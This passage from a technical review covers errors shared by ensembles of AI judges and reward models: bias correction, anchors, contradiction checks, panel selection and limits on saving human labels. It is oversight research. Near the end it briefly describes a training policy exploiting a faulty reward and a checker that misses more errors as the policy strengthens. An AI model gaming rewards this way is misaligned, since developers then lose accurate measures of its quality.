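Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the entries in their table are their own judgements, not measurements. For the three entries marked with an asterisk, they are less pessimistic in the table than in the text, where they treat a jump in capabilities as a problem for Scientist AI, and deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification. They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which might fail in different conditions.

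The entries don't give probabilities either. Dung and Mai count a technique as failing under a condition if its chance of failure is more than negligible, which could mean 2% or 90%. Two techniques marked "fails" in the same row might fail on different occasions. Estimating how strongly their failures are correlated would take experiments like Knight and Leveson's, with many trials and a trusted way to recognise failure.

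## Detecting and reducing errors that all evaluators share

Errors that all evaluators share are hard to detect because they don't make the evaluators' scores differ. Developers can always check where scores differ, but they seldom have a trusted way to recognise failure, which is why they use evaluators.

The mean score of $J$ evaluators has an error variance of $\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)/J$, where $c$ is the shared error and $u$ is each evaluator's own error. Afrin and Shihab compare this with the expected disagreement among the evaluators, which is $\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$ and doesn't depend on the shared error. Suppose five evaluators share no error, and their own errors each have variance 1. Their disagreement is 0.8, and the error variance of their mean is 0.2. Another five share an error with variance 0.9, and their own errors each have variance 0.1. Their disagreement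 is 0.08, but the error variance of their mean is 0.92, so a developer who chose the group that agreed more would get the less accurate mean score.

Disagreement can still point to ambiguous prompts or badly calibrated evaluators. Gleave and Irving found it less useful for choosing which examples people should label. Afrin and Shihab used it to choose training prompts. Over three pairs of training runs, policies trained on high-disagreement prompts scored an average of 0.023 points higher than those trained on random prompts (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069), so the test was too small to show whether the method helps.

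### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

The next table gives two accounts of the same scores, using three responses from the earlier invented example.

| Response | Scores from A, B, C | Quality, first account | Errors, first account | Quality, second account | Errors, second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 9, 9, 9 | 3 | 6, 6, 6 | 9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Short | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 6, 6, 6 |
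| Off topic | 8, 2, 2 | 2 | 6, 0, 0 | 2 | 6, 0, 0 |

In the first account, the long response lacks substance and all three evaluators overrate it. In the second, the long response is excellent and the short one contains a mistake that all three miss. Each score is the sum of the response's quality and the evaluator's error, and these sums are the same in both accounts, so the means and the disagreement are also the same.

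Afrin and Shihab prove that this is always possible. For any amount $h$, which can differ from response to response as long as it averages zero,

$$r_j = q + c + u_j = (q + h) + (c - h) + u_j.$$

Adding $h$ to the true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so the scores alone can't distinguish true quality from shared error. Adding more evaluators doesn't solve this. If a fourth evaluator gave the long response a 3, either that score or the other three could be wrong. To determine which, a developer needs further assumptions or information from outside the ensemble.

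### Assumptions about the form of the error

A developer who suspects a particular bias, such as a preference for long answers, may try to estimate it from the judge's choices and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the choices don't contain the necessary information. In the usual model, the log-odds that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ are

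$$\theta_a - \theta_b + \beta\,(x_a - x_b),$$

where $\theta$ is quality, $x$ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and $\beta$ is the length bias. If one raises the quality of every long answer by a point and lowers $\beta$ by a point, every predicted choice stays the same. In 48 sets of comparisons by real judges, all values of $\beta$ fitted equally well, and multiplying the number of comparisons by 26 made no difference.

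Standard software still returns an estimate, because it assumes that quality and length are unrelated. Xu and colleagues built test sets of 30 answers for which this was true. For one small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that the judge identified from 50% to 82%. When better answers do tend to be longer, the correction removes real quality along with the bias. It began to do harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

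A developer can avoid that assumption by writing the same content in a terse version and an elaborated one, so that quality is equal and any consistent preference is bias. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version in every pair. It marked down answers padded with obvious filler, though, so a developer who tested only padding would have missed the bias. This test works only for a feature that somebody has thought of and can add without changing the answer's quality.

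*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combines judges' scores without requiring the developer to name the bias. It examines the correlations among the scores, sets aside direct links between particular judges, which it assumes are few, and explains the rest by a small number of hidden factors, such as quality and wordiness. The version for numerical scores assumes the strongest factor is quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor. Across 12 public benchmarks, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges.

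But if wordiness affects the scores more than quality does, the method will identify wordiness as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice of factor against a small set of human ratings when this error seems possible. Afrin and Shihab tested the method on school mathematics, with five reward models choosing among 32 candidate answers. It selected a correct answer on 9.2% of prompts, compared with 10.0% for the plain mean, a difference well within the margin of error.

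### Anchors from outside the ensemble

An anchor is information about target quality that comes from outside the ensemble, such as an exact answer key or careful human labels. With a perfect anchor, a developer can subtract the true quality from each score to get its error. Even a few trusted labels can help. Xu and colleagues used them to test whether to switch on their length correction for a given judge and task. With ten or more labels, this test never switched the correction on wrongly in 6,000 decisions, although their sample can't rule out an error rate of up to 6%.

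Researchers often use a larger reward model or a stronger judge as the anchor, but its errors distort the result. If the anchor scores a response 2 points too low, every evaluator in the ensemble appears to overrate that response by 2 points more than it really does, which looks exactly like a shared error. If the anchor's errors have variance $\tau^2$ and are unrelated to the ensemble's, the measured error variance of the mean score is too high by $\tau^2$.

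Two anchors can correct for this. Let their errors be $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, both averaging zero. Measured against them, the ensemble's error is $\bar e - \eta_1$ and $\bar e - \eta_2$. If $\bar e$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are all independent, the cross terms average out when one multiplies the two measurements, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e - \eta_1)(\bar e - \eta_2)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e).$$

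Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation with four evaluators, where the true variance was 0.625. As the anchors became noisier, the estimate from one anchor rose to 1.626, while the estimate from two stayed at about 0.623.

The correction fails if the anchors share the ensemble's errors. For example, if both anchors overrate long answers by the same amount as the evaluators do, the overrating cancels in both measurements and the ensemble appears to have no length bias. The three language models that served as a reference panel in the rubric experiments could have had the same problem. Two anchors are therefore most useful when they work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge.

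On many tasks, it isn't clear that a good second anchor exists. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that the models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When two anchors tend to rank answers in opposite orders, at least one of them is a poor measure of quality, but we can't tell which from their scores alone.

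Even with exact answers, the measurement takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used exact answers and one of the reward models to calculate a guaranteed limit on how much an ensemble would overrate the answer it selected. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was no tighter than the one that follows from the range of possible scores. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

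### Contradictions that prove a shared error

Some errors can be proven without any anchor, because an evaluator that accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about at least one of them. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this to find errors that two evaluators share. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and ask both evaluators about each claim separately. If both evaluators accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which claim is false.

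Suppose two evaluators judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so a developer can prove these 6 shared errors without labels. In the other 4, at least one evaluator accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Without labels, this looks the same as accepting the true claim and rejecting the false one, so these 4 errors stay hidden. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the unlabelled verdicts can reveal them without extra assumptions. The argument is like the one about scores. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair turns a correct verdict into a shared error but changes nothing a developer can observe.

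The check was tested on 15 open models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. When the models answered yes or no, it proved between 71% and 98% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. These figures were high partly because the models said yes too readily and so often contradicted themselves. Correcting for this bias lowered the range to between 30% and 78%. Training evaluators to be consistent makes the check less useful, since their remaining errors seldom produce a contradiction. The check also needs pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, and these are easy to write for arithmetic but hard to write for the quality of an essay.

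Gorbett and colleagues had some success using evaluators' confidence to find false claims that all the evaluators accepted. When people review the tenth of jointly accepted claims on which the evaluators were least confident, 23% turn out to be false, compared with 10% in a random selection. A detector trained on labelled errors worked well on the dataset those errors came from but much less well on new datasets.

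### When accuracy matters more than variety

The usual advice for reducing shared errors is to choose evaluators that differ more from one another. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that shows how much this can achieve. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that two evaluators accept, and $\rho$ the correlation between those errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

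The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. Choosing a less similar partner reduces only the second term, while choosing a more accurate one usually reduces both. The table applies the formula to four possible partners for an evaluator that accepts 20% of false claims.

| Partner | False claims the partner accepts | Error correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
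| Similar | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| More different | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| More accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |
| More different but less accurate | 27% | 0.26 | 10.0% |

Cutting the partner's error rate by 5 points helps as much as lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If the less correlated partner is 7 points less accurate, the new pair does slightly worse than the original pair.

Much the same pattern appears in real models. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true, and compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one type of probe, mixing families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both probes in a pair accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35,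 while the rate of joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Some of that rise came from two models that were less accurate than average and, as the only models from their families, could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, joint acceptance on the second type of probe was 8.4% for both kinds of pair, and the first result did not change. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

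Replacing the models' own yes-or-no answers with probes helped more, again because it improved accuracy. The share of false claims jointly accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Of that 4.2-point drop, 3.9 points came from the first term of the formula and 0.3 from the second. The comparison favours the probes, though, because Gorbett and colleagues trained them on labelled claims and used the models' answers as they were.

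Variety can still help. Separately pretrained reward models made better ensembles in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, but those models were about equally accurate, so the developer did not have to sacrifice accuracy for variety.

### Choosing members by what they add

Turkmen and colleagues consider both accuracy and variety when choosing a panel of evaluators. They prove that if evaluators err independently and each is right more than half the time, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate ones. So the only reason to choose a less accurate evaluator over a more accurate one is that their errors are correlated with those of other evaluators.

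One way to build a panel from correlated evaluators is to add one model at a time, using mutual information, which measures how much a set of verdicts reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. Each step adds the model whose verdicts most reduce the uncertainty left by the members already chosen. Adding a near-copy of an existing member, or a model that guesses at random, reduces that uncertainty very little, however different the random guesses are from the other verdicts.

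A correlated error can even be useful under this measure. If labelled examples show that two members usually make a certain mistake together, and that a third member is usually right when they do, the pattern of their three verdicts helps identify the correct answer. A majority vote can't use this information, so Turkmen and colleagues replace it with a rule that chooses the answer that was most often correct in labelled examples with the same pattern of verdicts.

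They tested this on true-or-false medical questions with 12 models. The method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Panels of five chosen this way were wrong 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A rule that rewarded accuracy but penalised all similarity levelled off at an error rate of about 17.3%, because it picked weak models early. Its third choice was GPT-4.1-nano, which was right only 66.8% of the time.

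The method gained less than one percentage point using about 6,700 labelled questions. It also gets harder to apply as the panel grows, and its advantage disappears with large panels. Twelve true-or-false verdicts can form 4,096 patterns, many of which rarely or never occur in the labelled data.

### How far a judge can replace human labels

Anchors and careful selection both require labels, so developers want to get more out of each label. A common method is to have a judge mark many answers and use a few human labels to correct its average. Suppose a judge passes 85% of a model's 10,000 answers. On 200 answers that people have also marked, the judge passes 84% and people pass 78%. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high on these, so the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 79%.

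Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many human labels such methods can save. It applies to any method that gives an unbiased estimate from pass-or-fail marks on randomly chosen answers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, the judge can make each human label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

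labels, however many answers it marks. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a judge gives the correct verdict on 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Then $\rho^2$ is about 0.26 and the limit is 1.36. A developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs about 735.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Developers usually face this limit when they test a new model that is better than any available judge. The proof makes no assumption about how the judge reaches its verdicts, so it also applies to the majority vote of a panel.

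The limit applies even to a judge that often agrees with people. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge passes 90% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the true marks 82% of the time and its average mark is right, but its marks carry no information about which answers are correct, so it saves no labels.

Uncorrected marks can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 true-or-false questions, gets 80 right, and marks other models by whether they agree with it. Model A gets 85 right, including the judge's 80, and model B gets 95 right, including the same 80. Model A scores 95 because it agrees with the judge on those 80 questions and on 15 that both get wrong. Model B is more accurate but scores only 85, because it shares just 5 of the judge's mistakes.

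In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the saving stayed below a factor of two when judge and model were similar in ability. For pass-or-fail marks, it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit of two also doesn't apply where judging an answer is much easier than producing it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a correction that suits one model may not suit another. A developer comparing two models may therefore need separate human labels for each.

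### Adding a different kind of evidence

A developer can add a check that works differently from the existing judges, such as running a program, verifying a proof or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. These checks also make errors, but often different ones from those language models make. In one comparison on competition mathematics cited by Gupta and Joshi, a rule that compared final answers with an answer key rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

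Developers can use this difference by accepting every answer the rule accepts and using a model to check only the answers the rule rejects. In one training experiment, this improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. A similar combination with another model improved results by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

Each kind of check has its own gaps:

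| Check | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer matches | Correct answers in an unexpected form, or a wrong key |
| Software tests | The program passes these tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Formal proof | The formal statement is true | A formal statement that doesn't express the intended problem |

Automatic checks can often be wrong. On science questions, answer-matching rules recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Researchers sampled tasks from a widely used programming set and, for 28.5% of them, found an incorrect program that passed the tests. Measured outcomes can mislead too, as users' thumbs-up ratings appear to have done in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

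Strong checks can help even if a developer uses them sparingly. Some researchers train a model to match its own most common answer, which tends to reinforce its mistakes. When one group rewarded that answer only if the proof checker Lean had verified it, the model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers. In another study, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully rather than at random.

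Sparse checking works less well against a policy that has learned to exploit a specific error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, an exact check on every tenth training step only delayed the damage. Preventing a collapse required checking every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the words that triggered the faulty reward.

A check that was accurate before training may also become less accurate as the policy improves. In one study, a language-model checker without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.
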